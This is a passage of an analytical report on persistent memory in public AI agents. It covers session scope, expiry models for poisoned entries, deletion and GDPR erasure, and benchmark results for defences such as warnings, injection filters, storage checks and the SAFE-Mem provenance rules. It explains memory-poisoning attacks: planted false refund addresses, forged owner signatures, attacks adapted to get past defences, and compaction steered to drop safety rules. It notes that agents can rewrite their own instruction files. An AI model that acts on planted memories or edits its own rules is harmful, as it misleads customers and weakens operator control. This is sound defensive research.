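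Core instructions need stricter protection than memory because they determine how the agent treats everything else. In OpenClaw, only people are supposed to write the instruction files. But these files are in the agent's workspace, and OpenClaw warns that a session can edit workspace files if its tools allow it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their workspace files. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on the "human only" label unless they also make the instruction files read-only for the account that runs the agent.

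The same precaution applies to Hermes, whose commands run directly on the host machine by default. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* warns that the agent has the same file access as the user's account. Even with its memory tools off, an agent with shell access could probably change the file that defines its character.

### Scope

OpenClaw's default scope puts private messages from everyone into one shared session. This suits a personal assistant but is risky for a public agent. If two customers write privately to a shop's agent, it reads the second customer's question with the first customer's conversation already in its context.

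The operator can instead separate private messages by sender, by sender and channel, or by sender, channel and account. OpenClaw recommends separating them by sender and channel. Group chats are separate from one another by default.

An agent's conversations all use the same workspace memory files, even when they run in separate sessions. A claim from one customer's session could enter a daily note that the agent finds while answering someone else.

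Session scope also affects recall. OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* says that recall from other private conversations is on by default unless the operator has configured any separation of private messages. Operators who have configured separation can still turn this recall on explicitly. Groups and public channels don't take part in it.

Default settings can also let one agent read another's conversations. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.9.2*, agents with session tools can by default read and search other agents' conversations, including those with other users. OpenClaw advises running separate servers for users who don't trust one another. A shop that runs a public support agent alongside a staff assistant would need separate servers, or at least narrower access settings.

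Hermes keeps a separate memory for each profile, a configuration with its own files, so bots on different profiles don't share notes. But Hermes loads the same two files into every session with a given bot, so all of that bot's users share one set of notes. One customer's preference can easily end up in the file meant to describe "the user". Giving each customer a separate profile would avoid this, but it would be impractical for a shop with thousands of customers.

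### Age limits and their substitutes

Neither OpenClaw nor Hermes deletes memory entries by age. Hermes instead limits the size of its memory files. When a file is full, the model chooses what to remove, so it can keep a false entry that looks important and remove true ones.

OpenClaw ranks older daily notes lower in searches. A note's score halves every 30 days, so after t days it is multiplied by

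2^(−t/30)

That leaves one-eighth of the original score after 90 days and about 0.02% after a year. But OpenClaw checks whether a note is relevant enough before applying this reduction, so age can lower a note's rank but can't disqualify it. A search returns up to six results by default. If nothing newer matches the question, the agent can still retrieve a year-old false claim. Age doesn't lower the scores of core memory files.

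When inactive sessions reach OpenClaw's 30-day limit, it archives eligible ones instead of deleting them, and automatic cleanup doesn't remove those archives. OpenClaw does delete short-lived automated sessions.

Other products do offer an age limit. In Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, a developer can keep conversation context for 0 to 365 days, according to AWS's *MemoryConfiguration*. In OpenSearch, a search engine that can store agent memory, expiry is off by default. Once the operator turns it on, OpenSearch can remove long-term entries based on their age or number, except pinned ones.

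Lam and colleagues propose a gradual version of expiry. In Lam and colleagues' framework, which uses a decay formula from earlier work, an entry's relevance w falls with the time since the agent last retrieved it:

w = exp(−(time / η)^κ)

Here η sets how quickly relevance falls and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system archives or deletes the entry when w drops below a threshold θ, which happens after

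time = η × (−ln θ)^(1/κ)

With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and θ = 0.1, for example, an entry lasts about 69 days after its last use. Every retrieval restarts this period, so a false claim about refunds that the agent retrieves once a week would never expire and would keep misleading customers. Counting from the date the agent stored the entry would avoid this, but would also remove true entries that the agent still uses.

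### What expiry does to poisoned entries

A simple model shows how much a fixed age limit can help. It is illustrative, and its inputs are invented. Suppose an average of λ poisoned entries enter the store each day and each one lives for T days. After the first T days, the average number in the store at any time is

λ × T

The table assumes one new poisoned entry every two days, so λ = 0.5.

| Expiry | Poisoned entries in the store |
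|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 15 |
| None | 182.5 after one year, and still rising |

If entries expire after a week, the store holds about 98% fewer poisoned entries than it would after a year without expiry, but it is rarely free of them. If poisoned entries arrive independently at random, the chance that the store has none at a given moment is e^(−3.5), or about 3%. For it to have none half the time, entries would have to expire after about 33 hours, which would defeat much of the purpose of having memory.

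The model counts entries, not harm, and a single entry that comes up often can mislead more people than a dozen that never do.

Expiry works less well if poisoned entries produce copies of themselves, as they did in MemoryDojo. Suppose each poisoned entry produces r copies a day, and each copy gets its own full lifetime of T days. One entry then produces rT copies before it expires. If rT is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the average number in the store settles at

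λT / (1 − rT)

If rT is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. The poison then sustains itself even after the attacker stops.

| Copies per entry per day | 7-day expiry | 30-day expiry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 4.1 | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.7 | Keeps growing |

At 0.1 copies a day, the limit is an expiry of 10 days. In this model, a 30-day expiry would let the poison persist after every original entry has expired, even though that setting might look reasonably cautious.

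Real stores won't grow forever, because they may have size limits or merge similar entries. Some copies will also be too vague to do harm. MemoryDojo measured how often newer entries carried the planted content, not how many copies each entry produced per day, so it doesn't provide a realistic value for r.

A better rule would be for each copy to inherit the original's expiry date, so that every descendant of a poisoned entry disappears along with it. With 0.1 copies a day and 30-day expiry, the average number of poisoned entries would settle at λ(e^(rT) − 1)/r, or about 95, instead of growing. That is still a lot, but it would fall to zero within 30 days of the attacker's last success. The rule requires reliable records of which earlier entry each new one came from.

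### Loading and searching

OpenClaw loads its core files automatically only if they come from an acceptable source. The agent normally has to search for daily notes, which limits a poisoned note's effect on unrelated conversations.

Daily notes are an exception. According to OpenClaw, notes from today and yesterday load automatically when somebody starts a new session with a plain reset command. An operator who resets the agent because it is behaving oddly may therefore bring back the note that caused the trouble. Inspecting both days' notes before resetting would be safer.

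An external memory service can add to what Hermes loads. With Mem0, Hermes automatically stores facts from conversations and receives relevant ones before each turn. Mem0's *Hermes Agent* describes a managed cloud version, which is the default, and one that operators can run themselves. The cloud version gives another company a copy of what customers said, so operators also have to check there when somebody asks for deletion.

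### Inspection and rollback

Both agents keep their main memory in text files that a person can read. Hermes also has a timeline of saved memories and procedures, which the operator can edit or delete. OpenClaw writes a summary of each dreaming run, including how many entries it added, merged or replaced.

By default, Hermes posts a short message in the chat when its background review saves something. This is useful in a private assistant, where the user can check the new entry, but in a public agent an attacker could learn from the message that an attempt to plant something has worked. The more detailed setting also shows a preview of the change. The operator can turn the messages off without affecting the review.

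Before dreaming rewrites OpenClaw's main memory file, it saves the previous version. It also rejects any rewrite that would remove more than 25% of the existing entries. This limit prevents a large loss in a single rewrite, but smaller losses can still add up. After five rewrites that each removed a quarter of the remaining entries, only about 24% of the originals would be left (0.75⁵).

Rolling a file back to an earlier version may restore a hostile entry that somebody has since deleted, and it will remove any useful corrections made after that version. Rolling back also can't reverse what the agent did. OpenClaw lets users rewind a chat to an earlier message, but this doesn't undo file changes or recall sent messages. If the agent gave ten customers the wrong refund address because of a false entry, the operator still has to contact them.

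In their survey, Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or discarding it. They call rollback the rarest capability.

### What deletion misses

OpenClaw's `memory forget` command is the more thorough of the two agents' deletion tools. The operator selects sessions by identifier, participant or external source and previews the result before running the command. It removes the memory entries it can trace to those sessions, along with their search data and related copies in saved versions of the memory file. It also records the sessions as forgotten, so dreaming and indexing won't restore them. This addresses part of the loop Wang and colleagues described, in which an agent relearns a deleted rule from old records.

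Tracing entries to sessions can cause OpenClaw to delete information that other people also provided. If ten customers reported that a delivery service was slow and dreaming merged their reports into one entry, deleting one customer's session removes the whole entry. OpenClaw doesn't ask a model to remove only that customer's share, since the result could easily still contain it. The other nine reports may support a new entry later, but OpenClaw doesn't guarantee this.

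Selecting by participant also finds only the sessions a person took part in, because it doesn't search the text for names. If a customer told the agent about a neighbour's illness, the neighbour couldn't have the remark removed this way unless the operator found the session by some other means.

In Hermes, a person or the agent deletes individual entries. A deleted entry disappears from the file immediately but stays in the context of existing sessions, because Hermes copies the file only when a session begins. A session on a messaging platform may run for weeks, so after removing a poisoned entry, the operator should start a new session in every chat where the agent is active. OpenClaw refreshes eligible core files on every turn, so it doesn't have this delay, although the old text may remain in the conversation.

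The table shows which copies each tool reaches.

| Copy | OpenClaw `memory forget` | Deleting a Hermes entry |
|---|---|---|
| The entry | Removed if its source session is on record | Removed |
| Merged entries and summaries | Removed if tracked, but untracked paraphrases remain | Remain |
| Procedures based on it | Unknown | Remain, with separate deletion |
| Original conversation | Remains | Remains, and the agent can search it |
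| Backups | External backups remain | Full backups keep a copy |
| Other agents' stores | Remain | Remain |
| Model provider's logs | Remain | Remain |
| Trained weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Procedures are especially easy to overlook. A support bot might turn several complaints into a routine for handling refunds. If one of those complaints contained a false claim, the routine would still reflect it after the claim itself was no longer stored. Deleting a procedure in Hermes moves it to an archive, from which it can be restored.

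Deleting a conversation may not remove every copy of it. OpenClaw usually keeps an archive of a deleted transcript. Hermes can make a full backup before each update and keep the latest five, although by default it takes only a smaller snapshot of critical files. Because the limit is on the number of backups rather than their age, an operator who rarely updates could keep a full backup for a year or more. Restoring any of these copies could also bring back what was deleted, so operators need a list of deletions to repeat after a restore.

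Removing data from a model's trained weights is even harder. If a developer has trained a model on conversations, as Cursor does, deleting the conversations doesn't reverse the training. The operator can retrain from an earlier version or use methods that try to make the model forget particular data, but excluding a conversation before training is much easier.

### Model providers' logs

An operator that uses a model over the internet sends the provider the user's message and any memory entries in the context. A stored entry can therefore appear in the provider's logs each time the agent retrieves it, even long after the original conversation.

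In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both normally kept the inputs and outputs of their developer services for up to 30 days, with exceptions such as legal duties and suspected misuse. Both also offered approved business customers zero-retention arrangements, under which they generally didn't keep this material after producing the response. Providers change these terms, so an operator should check what its current contract says and which features the contract covers.

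Information can stay in a provider's logs after an operator deletes it from an agent's memory, and how long it stays depends on when an agent last recalled it. Suppose an agent recalls a customer's address on 1 March, the operator deletes the entry on 2 March, and the provider keeps logs for 30 days. The address could remain in the logs until 31 March. If another agent still has a copy and recalls it on 20 March, the new log could last until 19 April.

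Zero retention at the model provider does not affect the operator's own copies. A public agent can use a model whose provider keeps no logs and still store every conversation indefinitely in its own database. With a local model, no model provider receives the conversations, but an external memory service may still hold a copy.

### Storage limits and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data even when it is public. When a shop runs a support agent, the shop is normally the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. It can't pass that responsibility to the agent or to the maker of the memory software.

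The GDPR's storage limitation rule lets the operator keep data that identifies someone only for as long as its purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. In the case of the customer who asked a shop to hold her parcel because she would be in hospital, the shop needs the delivery instruction until the parcel arrives, and perhaps for a while afterwards in case she complains. The agent probably won't need the reason for her absence a year later. That reason is also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

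A single expiry period for the whole store would fit this rule badly, because delivery instructions and language preferences serve different purposes. The operator could sort entries by purpose and give each kind its own period. The GDPR also requires default settings that protect personal data, including by limiting how long it is stored and who can access it. An agent that keeps every conversation until somebody intervenes will be hard to reconcile with that requirement, even if its software came configured that way.

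A person can also ask the operator to erase their data. The operator must comply if, for example, it no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent that the operator relied on, or the agent should never have stored the data. The operator must act without undue delay and normally has a month to tell the person what it has done. It can extend this deadline by two months for complex or numerous requests. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

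The duty extends beyond the main memory file. The operator also has to tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the operator made the data public, it has to take reasonable steps to inform other organisations using the data. A public agent that repeated a customer's remark in a reply may therefore leave its operator with more work than one that only stored it.

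OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), approved on 25 August, lists GDPR erasure among the reasons for its deletion command. But OpenClaw warns against treating the command as proof of regulatory compliance. After running it, an operator still has to check transcripts, backups, other agents and outside services.

To handle deletion requests reliably, the operator needs to already have a record of where copies go. It also needs a way to confirm who is asking, because otherwise strangers could pose as the customer and have entries deleted, giving them another way to damage the agent's memory.

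### When a court order stops deletion

A court can stop a company from deleting data. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The logs were potential evidence of how ChatGPT used newspaper articles.

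The order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and developers who used OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. Most of these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already preserved. A customer could have deleted a conversation in June and received confirmation, and OpenAI could still have had a copy in October.

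For European users' data, the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under the law of the EU or its member states, so an order from an American court does not qualify. The separate exception for legal claims may still apply, but an operator would need legal advice before relying on it to refuse an erasure request.

An operator can face a similar duty if its own agent's conversations become evidence. It would then have to stop the relevant records from expiring, but the agent wouldn't have to keep reading them. The operator could move the records to a restricted archive and delete them from persistent memory, which would preserve the evidence without letting it influence the agent's replies.

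The order also affected developers with short retention differently from those with zero retention. Logs that OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days now had no deletion date, but the order did not cover developers with a zero-retention agreement because OpenAI had no logs of their conversations to preserve.

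## Tests of protections and what they cost

Product documentation describes the settings operators can choose, but not how well those settings hold up when somebody tries to get around them. Researchers have tested protections written into the agent's instructions, as well as protections applied when the agent reads text, is about to store an entry, or recalls or uses one.

### Instructions not to store outside content

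Telling the model not to store outside content adds almost no overhead. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on models that write their own memory. The first was a plain warning not to form memories because of something in outside material. The second was an optimised warning, which a program kept rewriting to stop attacks that had got through. The third put markers around outside content and added a strict reminder, and the fourth combined the markers with the plain warning.

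The researchers first used the attack they had developed against unprotected models. They then developed an adapted attack by the same process, this time with access to the protected prompts. The table shows the share of planted behaviour entries that each model stored, first under the original attack and then under the adapted one.

| Model | No protection | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Markers | Warning and markers |
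|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
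| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

(For DeepSeek with the optimised warning, the paper's text puts the adapted attack at 21.8%, but its tables put it at 25.2%.)

The plain warning had little effect on GPT-5.5 but stopped every attack on Gemini. The optimised warning worked very well against the original attack, but when the attack changed, Kimi stored almost two-thirds of the entries. An operator therefore can't assume that a warning tested on one model, or against one attack, will work for others.

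The adapted attack was sometimes weaker than the original, so it isn't a worst case either. A real attacker could try both. If we use the higher of the two rates, the best protection for each model leaves at most 3.4% on five models and 25.2% on DeepSeek. These results are encouraging, but they depend on choosing the protection after seeing the results, and an operator who switches models would have to test again.

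Neither the plain nor the optimised warning stopped models from saving things when a user directly asked them to. This is a narrow test of the warnings' side effects because it doesn't cover useful lessons from outside material, which the warnings prohibit models from storing.

These warnings are also written for hostile text that arrives in a document. A stranger who messages a public agent is one of its users, as the attacker was in Dong and colleagues' experiments, so telling the agent to trust users and distrust documents would do little against that stranger.

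### Filters on incoming text

A filter examines text before it can influence the agent. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters on the attacks in MPBench. The table separates attacks containing a recognisable command from those that look like ordinary content, such as a false fact, a false record of a past task or a tampered procedure.

| Filter | All attacks caught | With a command | Ordinary-looking | False alarms |
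|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor, using a 70-billion-parameter language model, did best but still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks.

These attacks get past a filter that looks for commands because they don't contain any. Suppose two posts are identical except for the address they give for refund requests. Neither tells the agent to do anything. To tell which address is false, the filter would need the shop's real address or a way to check whether the poster is allowed to announce a new one. Without that information, it has to treat both posts the same way, so it can catch more false addresses only by rejecting more true ones.

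Retraining on memory attacks raised PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking attacks from 18% to 47%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor didn't improve. Dash and colleagues conclude that the filters' weakness is structural. PIGuard's improvement suggests that the benchmark's false facts share some pattern a filter can learn, though a careful attacker might avoid that pattern.

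Tone alone can also greatly change how many attacks a protection catches. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra ran PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model on two versions of their attacks. PromptArmor caught 85% of the attacks written as orders and 6% of those written as polite requests or false statements. DataFilter caught no attacks in either version.

Filters work better when the attack contains an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an attack that relies on an instruction to store something, and the best document scanner they tried scored above 0.96 (out of 1) at locating the planted text. By contrast, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, found that Hermes's built-in scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks on the route the agent uses to update itself.

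Even a 1% false-alarm rate creates work on a busy account. Suppose 10 of 10,000 posts are hostile. At PromptArmor's overall rates, the filter would catch about 7 of them and also flag about 100 harmless posts, so a reviewer would find about one hostile post in every 15 flagged.

### Checks before storage

Seo and colleagues moved the check to when the agent stores an entry. A language model assesses whether each new or changed entry promotes an opinion that could influence the user's decisions. This check flagged 82.1% of 7,000 entries made from biased social media comments. A model-based injection filter flagged only 0.1% of the comments themselves.

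The two checks act at different points and look for different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the location matters. The entry check did best on entries about public figures (98.4%) and celebrities (91.4%) and worst on advertising (69.3%) and politics (63.0%). It missed almost a third of the advertising entries, which are probably the most relevant of these to a shop's agent.

It also wrongly flagged 56 of 1,000 harmless comments. The researchers had chosen neutral comments, whereas real customers often have strong opinions. A complaint that a new kettle leaks is one-sided, but the shop would want its agent to remember it. A false alarm does limited damage because it only keeps the agent from remembering the comment, and the user can still see the comment.

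Torres and colleagues combined a check before storage with another at recall, in a system called AM-Sentry. They tested three storage policies on five memory designs and four models. The loosest lets a model decide whether an entry seems useful. The middle one has a model score each entry from 0 to 1 for the reliability of its origin (o), the trustworthiness of its information (r), its type (t) and its usefulness (u). It then calculates

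U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o)

and stores the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact.

These formulas restrict strangers' instructions more tightly than their facts, which is a weakness for public agents. V is always zero for a fact, whoever supplied it. For example, if a stranger posts a false refund address and the model rates it as essential contact information from an unknown and untrustworthy source, then U = 0.6 and V = 0.1, so the agent stores it. In the tests, agents using this policy still stored at least 70% of planted entries on most combinations of model and memory design.

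The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects any entry that the model flags as able to change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first. Under this policy, agents running on three of the models stored an average of 15% of planted entries, but agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble following the format, stored 77%.

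The recall check then drops entries that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With both checks, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on Llama, compared with about 60% without protection.

The checklist seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly. In a simulated week of office work, it lowered most models' scores for how closely their answers matched the correct ones by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's score fell further because it blocked many legitimate entries. But most of the useful information in an office comes from colleagues and clients, whom the checklist rates as more trustworthy than outsiders. Nearly everyone who writes to a public agent is an outsider, so the same policy could discard much more useful information there.

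Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues' results for adapted attacks are a good reason not to treat 12% as an upper limit.

### Provenance and scope

A system can also leave the content alone and limit what each source's words may be used for. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, rank memory entries by how much they bind the agent:

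description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description records what a source stated, while a permission changes what the agent may do. Each entry c has a kind κ(c), which depends on its content, and an authority α(c), which is the highest kind its source may establish. Its effective level is

λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

The system treats text from an outside document only as a description. If a web page includes a claim that a shop's owner has approved a new supplier, the system records that the page contained the claim but does not treat it as permission.

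When a request q arrives, a model decides what kind of entry it needs, u(q), and whom it concerns, t(q). The agent may recall c only if

λ(c) ≥ u(q), and either u(q) = description or t(q) is in the scope of c

The owner can therefore ask what the page claimed and get an answer. But if she asks which supplier to use, the question calls for a preference, so the agent can't recall the page's claim. SAFE-Mem checks authority again before a tool call and refuses the call if it contains a name or number that wasn't in the request and came only from entries without enough authority.

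Li and colleagues tested this on a health-records agent whose users share one memory. They used Dong and colleagues' attack, which makes the agent look up the wrong patient for another user.

| Protection | Wrong-patient calls that ran | Useful memories removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares recalled entries with one another | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| Separate memory for each user | 0.0% | 71.4% |
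| SAFE-Mem without the scope check | 44.4% | 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The scope check was decisive here because the attacker was a genuine user. The planted records therefore had real authority, but only over the attacker's own requests.

With SAFE-Mem, the agent was still misled into writing code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the affected questions, but the system refused to run it. A refusal may leave the user without an answer, and an agent that replies without calling a tool might have passed on the mistake. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 30 questions. If so, the true rate of harmful calls could be as high as 10% even though the test found none.

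For harmless questions, the last column shows the share of recalled memories that each protection removed. It doesn't measure how many answers got worse, or privacy, which is often why an operator would separate users. SAFE-Mem's rule lets a request that needs only a description recall material from anyone. The rule guards against manipulation, so protecting privacy would need a separate limit on who may read what.

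Li and colleagues put all the MPBench cases into one user's memory. They compared SAFE-Mem with the strict form of another system, TMA-NM, which withholds everything derived from outside content. They also measured how often the agent gave the attacker's answer when its memory was empty.

| Memory | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6-terra | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o-mini | Saved requests recalled, GPT-5.6-terra | Saved requests recalled, GPT-4o-mini |
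|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Unprotected | 26.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Withholds outside content | 2.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

"Saved requests recalled" is the share of things users explicitly asked the agent to remember that the agent later used correctly. Withholding outside content reduced this share to nearly zero, because most of these requests came with a document attached. SAFE-Mem avoids the problem by labelling each sentence separately.

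The researchers also rewrote the attacks to target SAFE-Mem's design, for example by forging the owner's signature. This raised the success rate against an unprotected agent by up to 20 percentage points, but changed the rate against SAFE-Mem by no more than 1.4 points. Withholding unauthorised entries from the agent worked better than showing them labelled as mere descriptions. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6.2% of the time when the entries were withheld and 19.6% when they were labelled.

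SAFE-Mem needs 18–20% more model calls than unprotected memory. It also has weaknesses that matter for a public agent. In harmless cases where a document only suggested something about the user, the agent asserted it about half the time. SAFE-Mem also isn't designed to catch simple false statements. If a customer asks where to send a refund request, the system may classify the question as needing only a description, and a stranger's false address could then qualify.

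### The case for no persistent memory

Nearly all the protections above let some attacks through in at least some tests, and anyone can attack a public agent repeatedly. At a success rate of 2.6%, 100 independent attempts have about a 93% chance of at least one success.

Resetting an agent doesn't depend on recognising the attack. For Lin, Deng and colleagues, this is the main difference between fixed agents and those that update themselves. A reset clears a compromised session from a fixed agent, but an agent that can rewrite its memory, tools and instructions may have no unchanged part left from which to check the rest. Results on MPBench support this view, since even SAFE-Mem didn't match the results with an empty memory.

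A public agent may also lose less than a private assistant does by running without memory. Many of its users won't return, and the operator can supply general lessons by hand. If customers keep asking about a confusing returns page, somebody at the shop can correct the page, and every later session will use the corrected version. That way, a person decides what the agent reads. On this view, memory should stay off until the operator can name a task that needs it.

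### The case for memory with controls

Supporters of memory can agree that filters will always miss something and still reject this conclusion, because a rule about sources, unlike a filter, doesn't work by chance. In SAFE-Mem, an outside document can't establish more than a description, whatever it contains. Posting more copies or trying again doesn't help an attacker. Li and colleagues prove this from the rule, assuming the system correctly records where each sentence came from.

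Failures can still come from the model that decides what kind of entry a request needs. In that role, GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels on whether a request needed more than a description in 94.0% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did in 85.3%. But the model reads only the user's request, so an attacker can't influence it by posting hostile text elsewhere. The 93% calculation therefore probably overstates the risk from repeated attempts at the same target, though an attacker can still benefit from trying many different targets.

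An operator can also combine protections. If a filter missed 57.5% of attacks and an entry check missed 17.9% of those, about 10% would get past both (0.575 × 0.179). This estimate assumes that the two fail independently, but a subtle false fact might well get past both. The two figures also come from different attacks.

Human review could catch some of what the automatic checks miss, but these experiments did not test it. It would be more practical where the agent proposes few entries than on a busy account where nearly every entry comes from the public.

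Memory's benefits are large enough to justify some effort. In Gupta and colleagues' workplace tests, memory helped agents collect 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. Memory can also make an agent safer, since the impostor on Discord fooled Ash only in a channel where Ash couldn't see its own earlier refusal.

Turning the memory feature off isn't a complete safeguard. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that information can also persist through shared files.

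### Forgetting safety rules along with poison

Opponents of memory want the agent to erase everything at the end of a session, while supporters want it to delete hostile or outdated entries. Both approaches can remove information that keeps people safe. If a customer tells a restaurant's agent about a nut allergy in March, a stateless agent will have no record of it in April, and neither will one whose entries expire after a week.

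Compression can have the same effect. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tested methods that shrink the internal record a model keeps of a conversation. With the full record, the assistant recalled 97% of safety-critical facts that had not come up for a while. With compression, it recalled 83–87% if the compression method had access to the later question, and at most 1% if it didn't. The lower figure is the relevant one for real use, where the question comes after compression. The paper recommends keeping such facts in a separate memory that people can inspect, which supports a limited form of persistent memory.

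Compacting an agent's memory can also remove the agent's own rules. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested compaction on 50 agent configurations containing 622 constraints. A method that can't distinguish safety rules from surrounding text shortens both alike. One existing compressor kept 55%, 18% and 2% of the constraints under three conditions, presumably increasing degrees of compression. Putting detected constraints back afterwards raised these figures to 83%, 65% and 60%.

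*Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this loss by influencing compaction so that the summary omits a legitimate rule. Nothing hostile has to remain in memory, so a search for poisoned entries would find nothing. The paper's remedy is to pin constraints, preserving them through compaction instead of leaving them to the summariser. A shop could pin a rule such as never taking a refund address from a customer's message.

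Thorough deletion can also destroy a lot of harmless memory. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a deleted message unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, researchers deleted 1% of the messages.

| How the agent wrote its memories | Derived memories lost | Answer score before deletion | Answer score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary per session | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
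| Summaries of four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

A session summary depends on every message in the session, so deleting one message removes the whole summary. Shorter summaries limit this loss and would make it easier to remove entries derived from a poisoned one without losing the lessons stored alongside them. These scores are from before the system rebuilt any summaries from the remaining messages, so some of the loss may be temporary.

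A gentler option is to reduce an entry's influence instead of deleting it. The system in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gradually lowers the weight of suspicious entries in searches and maintains the weight of trusted ones. This leaves room to correct a mistaken suspicion. But Ding and colleagues point out that an entry with a lower weight is still in the store, and the right query can retrieve it. Lowering the weight may be a reasonable way to treat a doubtful claim, but it doesn't fulfill a customer's request for deletion.

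*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making retention and deletion auditable and, where possible, reversible. An operator who suspects an entry is poisoned could move it somewhere the agent can't read, check what else depends on it, and then delete or restore it. Personal data that someone has asked to have erased needs different treatment, because keeping a recoverable copy would defeat the purpose of erasing it.

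### A fair comparison

The survey by Lin and colleagues proposes a test that could help to settle the disagreement. An operator chooses tasks that depend on memory and measures the agent's performance on them, U. The operator then turns off every form of memory relevant to those tasks, leaves the other tools unchanged, and measures performance again as U₀. Memory passes only if

U ≥ u_min > U₀

where u_min is a minimum score fixed before the test. The system must also meet security requirements covering who may write and read entries, whether their origin is traceable, and whether rollback and deletion work. An agent can't pass by refusing to store anything, because its performance would then be no better than U₀.

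The test result would probably differ between tasks at the same shop. An agent that tells strangers the opening hours would do about as well without memory, so it would fail the test and should run with memory turned off. An agent that handles a repair over several weeks might do much better with memory, and could pass if its controls also worked.

SAFE-Mem's experiments come closest to this comparison, because they report both useful recall and the attack rate with an empty memory. But the MPBench runs used one owner's memory, and the shared-memory test had only about 30 affected questions. A test for public agents would need hundreds of users writing to the same agent, some of them lying, and would have to count both the users whom the controls wrongly ignored and those whom an attacker misled.
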